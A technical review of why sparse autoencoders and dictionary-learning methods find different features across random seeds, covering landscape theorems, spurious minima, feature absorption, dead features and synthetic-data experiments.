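Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, give a single explanation for the benign landscapes of matrix completion, matrix sensing (recovering a matrix from weighted sums of its entries) and robust principal component analysis (separating a low-rank matrix from sparse corruption). Their results include asymmetric problems, where M = UVᵀ has two different factors. In all three cases the loss is quadratic in the full matrix, and its second derivative roughly preserves the size of low-rank matrices, much as restricted isometry roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. As a result, some direction lowers the loss at every point that isn't globally optimal.

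The proofs also require a quantitative form of the saddle condition. At every point, the gradient must exceed a fixed size, the curvature in some direction must be below a fixed negative number, or a local minimum must be close by. Simple local search then finds the correct matrix from any starting point in polynomial time.

But training determines only the product, and the factors can still rotate without changing it. With 100 perpendicular columns of equal length and a random rotation, the chance formula gives a cosine of only about 0.3 for the best matches. Every run reaches the best loss, yet a feature-by-feature comparison shows almost no agreement. A benign landscape therefore guarantees only the best loss. For the features to agree as well, the solution must be unique, and dictionary learning relies on sparsity for that.

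### Square dictionaries

Most theorems about dictionary learning assume that the data come from a true dictionary and random sparse codes. In the common Bernoulli–Gaussian model, each feature is active independently with a fixed probability, and the strength of an active feature is normally distributed with mean zero.

A modest goal is to show that the true dictionary is a local minimum. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, prove this for dictionaries with as many features as dimensions. They minimize the L1 penalty (here the sum of the absolute feature strengths) over all pairs of dictionary and codes that reproduce the data exactly. Their proof requires enough data and a limit on how much the true directions overlap. For each direction, the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with all the others must be below 1 − p, where p is the probability that a feature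 is active.

The required number of samples grows only like K log K for K features. For K = 768 that is about 5,100 times a constant, far fewer than the combinatorial counts in the uniqueness theorems. But the result covers only the neighborhood of the true dictionary. Gribonval and Schnass found no spurious minima in two-dimensional experiments with enough sparse data, but they left open whether this holds in general and what happens when there are more features than dimensions.

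In *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) describe the whole landscape for a square, invertible dictionary. They rescale the data so that the true directions become nearly perpendicular, then search for one unit vector q at a time. If q matches a true direction, its inner product with a data point y is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. So they minimize the average of a smoothed version of |q·y|.

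Two perpendicular features are enough to show why this works. Suppose each is active with probability θ, and let q lie at an angle φ between them, from 0 to 90 degrees. Without smoothing, the average of |q·y| is

√(2/π) · [θ(1 − θ)(cos φ + sin φ) + θ²].

For θ = 0.1 this is 0.080 at either feature and 0.110 halfway between them. Descent from any other angle leads to a true feature, and the starting angle determines which one. Sun and colleagues prove that, in any number of dimensions, if θ is below 1/3 and there are enough samples, every local minimum is close to a true direction or its opposite, and every saddle has a downhill direction. The algorithm finds one direction, removes it from the problem, and repeats until it has them all. Runs with different seeds may find the directions in a different order but end up with the same dictionary.

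They also ran an experiment on real images, whose true dictionary is unknown. They cut each image into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and fitted a dictionary of 64 perpendicular directions 100 times, each time starting from a random dictionary. The final L1 costs differed by less than 0.1 percent. This suggests that the algorithm reliably reaches a global minimum, but they compared only the costs, not the dictionaries, so the experiment doesn't show that the runs found the same features.

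### Dictionaries with more features than dimensions

The method for square dictionaries doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, which have many more features than dimensions. It relies on finding a q that isolates one feature's strength across the whole dataset. In a wider dictionary the directions overlap, so some features have no such q.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, analyze an algorithm that alternates between finding sparse codes with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. If the dictionary starts close to the true one, the codes are accurate enough that each adjustment moves it roughly in the right direction. Each round then shrinks the dictionary's remaining error by a constant factor, down to a small limit, and a refined version of the algorithm makes that limit negligible.

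To count as close, each starting direction must be within a distance of about 1/log n of its true counterpart, up to order and sign, where n is the dimension. For n = 768, that distance is at most 0.15, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.99. The best match for a true feature among 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.16. Arora and colleagues therefore provide a separate algorithm that computes a suitable start from the data. Two runs that use it would end near the same dictionary, because the data, not the seed, would determine where they start.

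Their sparsity limit is also strict. The number of active features can be at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n), where μ/√n is the largest cosine allowed between two true directions. For n = 768 and μ = 1, the limit is about four active features even if the constant is 1.

Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, need no special initialization. They search for one true direction, a column of the dictionary, by finding the unit vector q that maximizes the average of (q·y)⁴ over the data samples y. With enough data, this is nearly the same as maximizing the sum of the fourth powers of q's cosines with the true directions. One large cosine contributes more to this sum than many moderate ones, so the best q is close to a single true direction. Under the theorem's assumptions, every local minimum of the corresponding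 loss has a cosine of at least 0.99 with a true direction.

The assumptions are:

- The codes follow the Bernoulli–Gaussian model, with each feature active less than a third of the time.
- The true directions cover the space evenly, in the sense that the sum of their squared cosines with any unit vector q is the same.
- No two directions have an absolute cosine of 1/40 or more.
- The dictionary has at most roughly three times as many features as dimensions.

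The last limit is stricter than it looks, because the permitted width approaches three times the dimension only as the largest cosine approaches zero. Under the theorem's constants, a dictionary with twice as many features as dimensions needs all cosines below about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is geometrically impossible in fewer than about 30 billion dimensions. The number of samples must also grow with the sixth power of the dimension, which for 768 dimensions is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

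In simulations, the method works at far greater widths than the theorem covers. Qu and colleagues recovered true directions from random starts for widths up to roughly the square of the dimension, or about 590,000 features in 768 dimensions. They conjecture that even problems this wide have no spurious minima, and they attribute the gap to loose bounds in their proof.

However, each run recovers only one column, and different starts lead to different columns. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, on the order of m log m runs were enough to collect all m columns. For 16,384 features, m log m is about 159,000. They note that recovering the whole dictionary at once would need new mathematical tools.

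### The theorems beside SAE practice

For comparison, the last row of the table describes the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, together with some common properties of SAEs.

| | Dictionary shape | Coherence (largest absolute cosine between features) | Active features | Codes | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | Square | Limit on each feature's combined cosines | Share p, traded off against coherence | Independent, mean zero | None; shows only that the truth is a local minimum |
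| Sun and colleagues | Square | No fixed limit | Under 1/3 | Independent, mean zero | Any start, one direction at a time |
| Arora and colleagues | Width proportional to dimension | At most μ/√n | About √n/(μ log n) at most | Nearly independent, mean zero | Alternating updates from a start near the truth |
| Qu and colleagues | At most about 3 times as wide as the dimension | Below 1/40 | Under 1/3 | Independent, mean zero | Random start, one direction at a time |
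| SAE practice | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | Often close to 1 | At most 64 of 16,384 | Never negative, often dependent | Random start, all features at once, learned encoder |

The theorems for square dictionaries don't apply to the GPT-2 dictionaries, which are 21 times as wide as their dimension. This shape also rules out the result of Qu and colleagues, because any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, which is above the result's limit of 1/40. Training produces dictionaries that exceed the limit by much more. Nelson and colleagues, citing work by Zhu and colleagues, point out that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions, because strengths can't be negative.

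Sparsity fits better. With 64 of 16,384 features active, an average feature is active at most 0.4 percent of the time, well below the limit of one third. But 64 is far more than the four or so that Arora and colleagues allow in 768 dimensions.

The assumptions about codes fail in two ways. Strengths that are never negative can't average zero when a feature is active, and features in language are not independent, as in the earlier example of dogs and animals. When Sun and colleagues plotted the loss for codes with correlated strengths, its shape stayed benign as long as the codes were sparse, which led them to think that sparsity matters more than independence. But only the strengths were correlated in those tests. Each feature was still switched on or off independently of the others, so the tests don't cover features that tend to occur together.

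The difference in algorithm may matter most. The global results for dictionaries concern a search for a single direction, whereas an SAE learns thousands at once, and what one feature captures changes what is left for the others. An SAE also has to produce its codes with a simple encoder, whose ReLU or TopK step breaks the smoothness that the saddle theorems require. Without that step and the sparsity penalty, an SAE would be a linear network, which Sun and colleagues list among the models with benign landscapes, but its features could again rotate freely.

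Newer theory is closer to actual SAEs but doesn't guarantee that training will find a good solution. The near-identifiability theorem of Nelson and colleagues applies to SAEs that already reconstruct well, and doesn't show that training will produce one. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyze an approximation to the SAE loss, with non-negative strengths and the usual activation functions. They find spurious partial minima, which are points where the loss is higher than necessary but can't be reduced by changing only the encoder or only the decoder.

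## Spurious minima in the sparse autoencoder objective

Tang and colleagues argue that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) loss lacks the benign landscape of matrix completion and has many spurious partial minima. They attribute two known faults of trained SAEs to these minima: dead features, which never activate, and feature absorption, in which a feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. If different seeds lead training to different minima, the dictionaries will differ too. Tang and colleagues posted the analysis in December 2025 and titled a January 2026 version *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

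### One objective for three kinds of model

The analysis covers SAEs and two of their relatives. A transcoder reads the input of one of the model's MLP blocks (the feedforward part of a layer) and predicts the block's output. A crosscoder reads activations from several sources at once, such as several layers, and reconstructs them all. Each of these models encodes an input h as a sparse code and decodes the code to approximate a target t, so they share the loss

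E‖t − W_dec σ(W_enc h)‖².

For an SAE, t is h. σ either leaves an entry unchanged or sets it to zero, as ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU do. Tang and colleagues omit the offsets b, and their theorems cover only reconstruction error, without an L1 penalty.

They assume that h and t are sparse sums of n true features. True feature j has the direction wⱼ in the input and vⱼ in the target, both of length one, and is inactive with probability at least S. If S is close enough to 1, two true features are almost never active together, and the loss is approximately

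L̃ = Σ Mⱼ ‖vⱼ − W_dec σ(W_enc wⱼ)‖².

Each term is the error on one true feature when it occurs alone. Its weight Mⱼ is the probability that the feature occurs alone, multiplied by the feature's average squared strength.

The approximation is off by at most n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared error on any input. Tang and colleagues state the result for values of 1 − S up to 1/n. At that limit the bound equals C, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed C anyway. The bound becomes informative only when n(1 − S) is far below 1. If every true feature is active with probability 1 − S, most activations then contain no features at all. By comparison, the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues use up to 64 features at a time, and Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark has about ten true features active at once.

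### Activation patterns and biconvexity

An activation pattern lists, for each SAE feature, the true features that activate it when they occur alone. Small changes to the encoder usually don't change the pattern, so the space of encoders divides into regions with one pattern each.

Within a region the loss is biconvex, meaning it is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and vice versa. (A convex function is bowl-shaped and has no spurious minima.) If the encoder is fixed, so are the codes, and the reconstruction is linear in the decoder. If the decoder is fixed, the reconstruction is linear in the encoder, because the pattern determines which entries σ sets to zero. In both cases the loss is a sum of squared distances between fixed targets and linear functions, which is convex.

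The loss isn't convex in the encoder and decoder weights together, because the reconstruction multiplies them. In the smallest case there is one encoder weight e and one decoder weight d, both positive, and the loss is (1 − de)². The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.32.

At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the SAE's objective. For the encoder, Tang and colleagues require this only for changes within its current region.

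### Two inputs that share one feature

Their example has two inputs of equal weight, e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and an SAE with two features, A and B. Here σ keeps only the stronger feature and only if it is positive. An SAE that gives each input its own feature has zero loss. But suppose that training has arrived at these weights:

| | Encoder | Decoder | Strength on e₁ | Strength on e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
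| Feature A | (1, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The SAE reconstructs both inputs as (½, ½). The squared error is ½ for each, so the loss is 1. Feature A responds to two unrelated inputs and feature B is dead.

The point is a partial minimum. Changing only the decoder can't reduce the error, because (½, ½) is the average of the two inputs and so has the smallest total squared distance to them. Changing only the encoder can't reduce it either, because the multiple of (½, ½) closest to each input is (½, ½) itself.

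It is also a spurious local minimum, since small changes to the encoder and decoder together don't reduce the error. After a small change to its encoder, B is still weaker than A on both inputs and stays off. With A alone, the SAE can only produce a rank-one approximation of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the best such approximation has a squared error of 1.

As in the earlier rank-one problem, however, many approximations of the identity matrix are equally good. If A's encoder and decoder both equal a unit vector u with positive coordinates, the reconstruction matrix is uuᵀ and the loss is again 1. In the example, u is at 45 degrees, and the other choices of u form a flat valley from one axis to the other. Two runs that stop in this valley at 10 and 80 degrees have the same loss, but the cosine between their A features is 0.34.

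The valley also has an exit at its end, where u = e₁. There, feature A no longer responds to e₂, so B can learn e₂ and bring the loss down to zero. The loss never rises along this route, but the valley floor is flat, so plain gradient descent has no gradient to move it towards the exit. Noise from random batches might still move a run there.

### How far the theorem reaches

Tang and colleagues generalize the example to SAEs with at least as many features as there are true features. They consider patterns in which the true features are divided into groups, at least one group contains two or more features, and each group activates its own SAE feature. According to their theorem, if some encoder produces such a pattern, there is a partial minimum with the same pattern and a loss above zero. Ten true features can be grouped this way in 115,974 ways, so the theorem implies a huge number of partial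 minima.

However, the proof shows only that the gradient for each encoder row is perpendicular to the row, when it needs to show that the gradient is zero. In the example the gradient is zero because the two inputs have equal weight. Suppose instead that e₁ has weight 3 and e₂ has weight 1. With A's encoder at (1, 1), the best decoder is (¾, ¼) and the loss is 1.5. Changing only the encoder, to (1.2, 0.4), lowers the loss to 1.2, so the starting point isn't a partial minimum. Alternately improving the encoder and decoder rotates A towards e₁. With these weights, no partial minimum exists in which both inputs activate A alone.

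The conclusion holds for any weights if all the true directions are linearly independent and those within each group have positive cosines with one another. The best single direction for a group then responds to every member. But the true directions can't be linearly independent when there are more features than dimensions, which is the situation SAEs are meant for. Partial minima may well exist there too, but this argument doesn't prove that they do.

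Even where a partial minimum exists, training may not stop at it. In the original example with equal weights, replacing σ with a plain ReLU allows A and B to be active together. At the partial minimum, B is off and its decoder is zero, so changing only its encoder or only its decoder has no effect. But if both are set to (0.1, −0.1), B activates on e₁ and corrects part of A's error, and the loss falls to 0.98. The point is therefore a saddle. When a loss is smooth, gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to such a point.

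Whether the point is a true local minimum depends on how far B's pre-activations are below zero. If B's encoder is (−1, −1), no small change can activate it on either input, so the point is a true local minimum even with a plain ReLU.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) gives separate evidence that the SAE loss can have many true local minima. In a simplified setting with d dimensions, the loss has 2ᵈ distinct local minimizers for some data points. Neither result shows how often training ends at a bad minimum. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't guarantee where gradient descent converges, and they didn't compare dictionaries across seeds.

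### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described feature absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it stayed off on the token "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Because the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly as the S feature normally would, it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Once they removed this component, ablating the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

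The cause is a hierarchy, in which a child feature ("short") occurs only together with a parent ("starts with S"). Let p and c be the directions of parent and child, both of length one and perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder | Decoder | Strength on p | Strength on p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent feature | p − δc | p | 1 | 1 − δ |
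| Child feature | c | c + δp | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, since (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c. But the total activation on the input p + c is 2 − δ, so an L1 penalty is smallest at full absorption (δ = 1), when the parent feature switches off.

In one toy data set, the parent feature is active 25 percent of the time and the child 5 percent. Full absorption reduces the average total activation strength from 0.30 to 0.25. Part of this reduction comes from the child's decoder direction growing longer, which is not possible in most training recipes. With decoder directions of length one, the average still falls to 0.27. An SAE trained on this data learned the absorbed solution, but when the child occurred independently of the parent, the SAE recovered all the true features.

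Absorption lowers the loss, so it is a poor example of a spurious minimum. Tang and colleagues explain it differently. In their example, one feature responds to three dog breeds while Border Collies have a feature of their own. They prove that if an encoder can produce a general dog feature, another encoder can produce this split, and they connect the split to their theorem on partial minima. However, their approximate loss omits every input on which two true features are active, and those are the inputs on which absorption lowers the loss in Chanin and colleagues' account. Tang and colleagues' definition also makes a dog feature shared by four breeds a polysemantic pattern with a loss above zero. The loss would be lower if every breed had its own feature.

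*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* supports the view that absorption comes from the objective. It derives conditions that every local minimum must satisfy in dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. These conditions imply that an optimal feature never activates only while another is active. A dictionary with the true parent and child features therefore isn't even a local minimum, so a better optimizer would move away from it.

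Something similar happens when a true feature spans a plane or larger subspace instead of a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a dictionary containing only copies of the subspace's axes is not a local minimizer of the L1 loss. Rotating a spare copy between the axes lowers the loss, because a unit-length point halfway between two axes needs a total strength of 1.41 from the axes but only 1 from a direction that passes through it.

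Absorption alone doesn't make runs disagree, since every seed could learn the same absorbed solution. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that it is the main cause of seed dependence. In their experiments, runs agreed less when more features could be active at once and more after longer training. If absorption were the main cause, the opposite would be expected, because absorption tends to become rarer with more active features and more common with longer training. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test may not detect it in SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

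### Dead features and resampling

Dead features fit Tang and colleagues' theory better. In their theorem, each true feature activates exactly one SAE feature, and there are at least as many SAE features as true ones. So if two true features share an SAE feature, at least one other SAE feature must be dead. A dead feature is hard to revive because it receives no gradient through its encoder.

Resampling, a common remedy, periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed inputs. In the two-input example, suppose resampling gives B the encoder (1.1, 0) and the decoder (1, 0). B now has a higher activation than A on e₁ and reconstructs it almost exactly, so the loss drops from 1 to 0.51. A is now active only on e₂ and can learn to reconstruct it.

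Tang and colleagues trained SAEs of width 131,072 on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 30,000 steps, with 4,096 activations per step, and in one case resampled dead features after 5,000 steps. The SAE with resampling reached a lower final loss, and they conclude that resampling helps training escape spurious minima. The result shows that ordinary training had not reached the lowest possible loss, but it could have been progressing slowly rather than stuck. Reviving dead features would also help if they had died for a reason unrelated to spurious minima.

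One such reason is known. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many features are dead before training begins. If the average activation μ is large compared with the variation σ around it (here a vector of standard deviations), a feature whose random encoder row points away from μ never receives a positive input. The expected share of features that die this way is

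Φ(−C/γ), with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The share is almost zero at γ = 1 and 39 percent at γ = 15. In a TopK SAE, features also die because others always beat them. With 64 of 8,192 features active, the corresponding formula gives 98 percent dead at γ = 15.

Something similar happened with AlphaFold3, a protein model with a γ of about 15, where 98 percent of features were dead at the start. Subtracting the average activation from the data reduced the share to under 5 percent. A common auxiliary loss for reviving dead features helped those that lost the competition, but not those whose inputs were always negative.

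In these cases the seed determines which features die, but bad minima aren't the original cause. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features for every language model they tried, so dead features alone probably don't explain why language-model dictionaries differ. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that some features trained on synthetic data fire so rarely that they count as dead, even with an auxiliary loss, and interprets them as a sign of poor local minima.

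### Telling the two explanations apart

Runs may disagree because the objective has several equally good solutions or because training stops at spurious minima. In their simplest forms, the two explanations predict different things:

| | Several equally good solutions | Spurious minima |
|---|---|---|
| Final losses across seeds | Equal | Unequal |
| Effect of better optimization | Runs still disagree | Runs agree more |
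| What would have to change | The objective or the data | The training procedure |

Tang and colleagues show that the approximate loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each true feature correctly on its own, and that this can happen without any SAE feature matching a true one. For example, take four ReLU features that form two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions in a plane. Without a sparsity penalty, they reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly however they are rotated, so two seeds could both reach zero loss with different features. An L1 penalty would favor the rotation with the smallest total activation on the data.

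Evidence from training over time doesn't fit neatly into either column. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 epochs. The average best cosine between them reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. If the solutions at epoch 20 had been equally good, we would have no reason to expect further training to bring them together. But reconstruction barely improved as agreement rose, which suggests slow movement along a nearly flat valley. Paulo and Belrose also saw agreement rise with training, but they attribute the disagreement between seeds to many local optima.

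Equal losses don't rule out spurious minima either, as the flat valley in the two-input example shows. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 256 true features in 64 dimensions, using 20 seeds in each of ten settings. Within each setting, the final losses agreed to three decimal places, yet no run recovered the true dictionary. The median true feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with roughly 0.35 for a dictionary of random directions. In the setting with the highest median, doubling the training time raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729.

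Without knowing the lowest possible loss, researchers cannot tell whether these runs found equally good solutions or equally bad ones. Plascencia leaves open how the runs compare with the global minimum, and whether the cause lies in the encoder, the data or the path that training takes. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* links absorption, splitting and dead features to the use of one encoder for all inputs. On synthetic data, researchers could start training an SAE from the true features. If it stayed near them and ended with a lower loss than the randomly started runs, those runs must have stopped short of the best solution. If it moved away while its loss fell, the problem would lie in the objective itself.

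## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

To start an SAE from the true features, researchers must know what those features are, so they generate the data themselves. They choose a set of directions, draw sparse codes at random, add up the active directions and train SAEs on the sums. They can then measure both recovery, which is how well a learned dictionary matches the true one, and agreement between two learned dictionaries. On a real model they can measure only agreement.

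If an SAE has exactly as many features as the data, runs that recover the true features well also agree with each other. If two runs each learn a feature with cosine r to the same true feature, the two learned features have a cosine of at least 2r² − 1 with each other, and about r² if their errors point in unrelated directions. For r = 0.95, these values are 0.81 and 0.90. However, high agreement doesn't guarantee recovery, because two runs can learn the same wrong features.

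### As many learned features as true ones

Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and generated 50,000 activations with three active features each. They trained TopK and ReLU SAEs of width 16 with five seeds, and measured recovery with the PW-MCC formula, using the true dictionary in place of one run. Recovery was 0.97 for the TopK SAEs and 0.63 for the ReLU SAEs. For both types, agreement between seeds rose and fell with recovery during training, so Song and colleagues propose PW-MCC as a substitute for recovery when the true features are unknown.

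A score of 0.63 is close to chance. In 8 dimensions, two random directions have an absolute cosine above 0.68 about 4 percent of the time. The probability that none of 16 random directions gets that close to a given feature is about 0.96¹⁶, or one half, so the median best match is about 0.68. One-to-one matching lowers the average to roughly 0.6 because two features can't be matched to the same direction. The ReLU SAEs peaked at 0.72 and then fell almost to chance.

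The data also put the ReLU SAEs at a disadvantage. The true strengths came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, and a ReLU SAE can't output negative strengths. It would need 32 features to cover 16 directions in both signs. The high TopK score suggests that the TopK encoder could output negative strengths, like the encoder in the uniqueness proof by Song and colleagues. The gap between the two designs may therefore be due as much to signs as to how each enforces sparsity. The ReLU runs are also weak evidence that PW-MCC can substitute for measuring recovery, since both measures would be near 0.6 for unrelated dictionaries.

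### Too many features, or too few

The true number of features in real data is unknown, so a real SAE is almost certainly too wide or too narrow. To test the effect of excess width, Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of width 160 on data with 80 true features, eight of them active at a time. Recovery of the true features was 0.95, but agreement between seeds was only 0.77.

Their explanation is that the SAEs learn several near-copies of some true features, and that different runs copy different ones. For example, suppose the true features A and B are perpendicular and each SAE has three features. One run learns A twice and B once, while the other learns A once and B twice. Both runs have found both true features, but one-to-one matching must pair the leftover A with the leftover B, so PW-MCC is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Gerasimov and colleagues use a rule that lets several features share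 a partner, which would give every feature a perfect match. Some of the disagreement caused by surplus width therefore comes from how PW-MCC matches features.

Song and colleagues tested the opposite case by training SAEs of width 80 on 800 true features in 20 dimensions. Recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60. The median best match for a random direction is about 0.67 among 800 directions and 0.56 among 80, so neither result is far above chance. Agreement rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67, and recovery barely changed when they divided the true features into 100 groups and drew all the active features of an activation from the same group.

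To imitate how some concepts are far more common than others in language, Song and colleagues made ten groups of 80 features and gave the i-th group a probability proportional to 1/i. The SAEs, again of width 80, allocated features to each group roughly in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group, which supplies 34 percent of activations, gets about 36 features, and the rarest, with 3.4 percent, gets fewer than two. The SAEs recovered common groups better than rare ones.

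Song and colleagues then scaled this up to 400,000 true features in 50,000 groups. With a width of 1,000, features that fired more often agreed more closely between runs, and the trend was stronger at a width of 10,000. They argue that one SAE can have too many features for common concepts and too few for rare ones. The smaller model doesn't show this, because even its most common group had only 36 learned features for 80 true ones. The absolute cosines in the larger model are hard to interpret because the chance level for 1,000 features in 20 dimensions is about 0.68, though chance alone wouldn't make agreement rise with frequency.

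### The wrong sparsity level

Anyone who trains a TopK SAE has to choose k without knowing how many true features are active. Song and colleagues tried values of k from 2 to 16 on data with 40 true features, eight of them active. They trained five SAEs of width 40 for each value. Recovery peaked at k = 8 and dropped sharply for smaller values but more gradually for larger ones, so they advise setting k slightly too high when in doubt.

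However, these activations had only 8 dimensions. Any eight linearly independent directions can reproduce every point in that space, so at k = 8 a perfect reconstruction doesn't require the true features. The peak might reflect the number of dimensions as much as the true sparsity.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, avoid this problem by using perpendicular features with more dimensions than features. Their smallest model has five features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. When they lowered the average to 1.8, the SAE's features for the other four directions each gained a component of the first. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative.

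The SAE with the lower average started from the true features, and training moved it away from them. So the problem here is the objective, not a failure to find the best solution.

A small calculation shows why mixing pays. Let a and b be perpendicular true features of strength 1, and suppose b is present in a fraction q of the activations that contain a. If the SAE may use only one feature, it can use the direction a + tb, with an average squared error of

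q(1 − t)² + (1 − q)t².

The error is smallest at t = q. When q = 0.5, the minimum error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the pure direction a. If the decoder's constant offset already supplies the average amount m of b, the best t is q − m, which is negative when b occurs less often with a than it does overall.

In a larger model, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and 11 active on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum when the limit is too low. With a limit of 18, which is too high, the SAE still learned many correct features, whereas the low limit affected every feature.

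A limit that is too low doesn't necessarily make runs disagree, since which features mix depends on correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed. But how the limit changes during training can affect which features an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved the limit gradually to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and held it there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started with a limit of 20 learned the true features, while one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. They think the second was stuck in a local minimum, although 5,000 steps might also have been too few for it to recover.

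They suspect that most SAEs for language models have too few active features. In the toy models, the average absolute cosine between an SAE's decoder directions was lowest at the true sparsity. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active features, and many public SAEs use fewer than 100. This evidence is suggestive, but in Gemma the measure hardly changed over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out very low numbers of active features than for finding the right number.

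### True features that share a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a model in which some features are much harder to tell apart than others. Its features are 100 directions in 32 dimensions, of which 80 are random and 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the dictionary violates the spark condition.

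Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with several seeds. Features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, but features associated with it reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. Together, these less stable features still spanned similar subspaces in different runs. They found the same pattern of unstable features and similar subspaces in SAEs trained on real data, and they conclude that runs may learn different directions within a shared region.

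Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25 percent rate. Two features match if the angle between them is less than about 46 degrees, so four directions at right angles are enough to match every direction in the plane. If each run placed 20 features in the plane at different angles, nearly all of them would reappear. The low rate implies that many of the learned features point partly out of the plane, or that each run has very few features in it. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, rotation alone could easily prevent matches, so the mechanism is more plausible in a real SAE than in the toy model.

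The data still contained information about the true directions in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, then subtracted the stable features' reconstruction, which left approximately one true direction from the plane. Grouping these remainders into 20 clusters brought the dictionary much closer to the 20 true directions. But when they put the cluster centers into the decoder, froze them and retrained the encoder, reconstruction didn't improve. The training objective therefore did little to favor the true directions.

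### Negative strengths and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues tested whether a better SAE could remove the disagreement. Their data had 4,096 random true features in 768 dimensions, with strengths of either sign. All SAEs had width 4,096 and 40 active features. Starting from a standard TopK SAE, they made three changes, one on top of another:

| SAE | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Overlap of active features |
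|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Penalty on overlapping features added | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The last column shows how much the codes of two runs overlap, calculated by matching the runs' features and dividing the number active in both by the number active in at least one. The multistep encoder computes its code in five steps, each after the first refining the previous code.

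Most of the gain in dictionary agreement came from allowing negative strengths. The data contain 4,096 features that can each be positive or negative, which makes 8,192 directions, twice as many as a standard TopK SAE can hold. If each run learned a random half of these directions perfectly, one-to-one matching would find a partner along the same line for 62.5 percent of the learned features. The rest would match at about the chance level, giving a PW-MCC of roughly 0.67. The measured 0.606 is not much lower, so the standard SAE's runs could disagree mostly because it has too few features to cover both signs.

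The stronger encoder mattered more for the codes. With negative strengths allowed, the dictionaries were already similar, but the runs still activated different features on the same input. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate sparse-coding algorithm and kept the dictionaries fixed, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so most of the disagreement in the codes came from the encoder.

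When the true directions came in clusters, the full set of changes raised dictionary agreement from 0.633 to 0.932. The penalty on overlapping features also helped in that case. These gains may not carry over to language models. If true strengths are never negative, a standard TopK SAE doesn't have to learn each direction twice, and the multistep encoder lowered agreement on real activations.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

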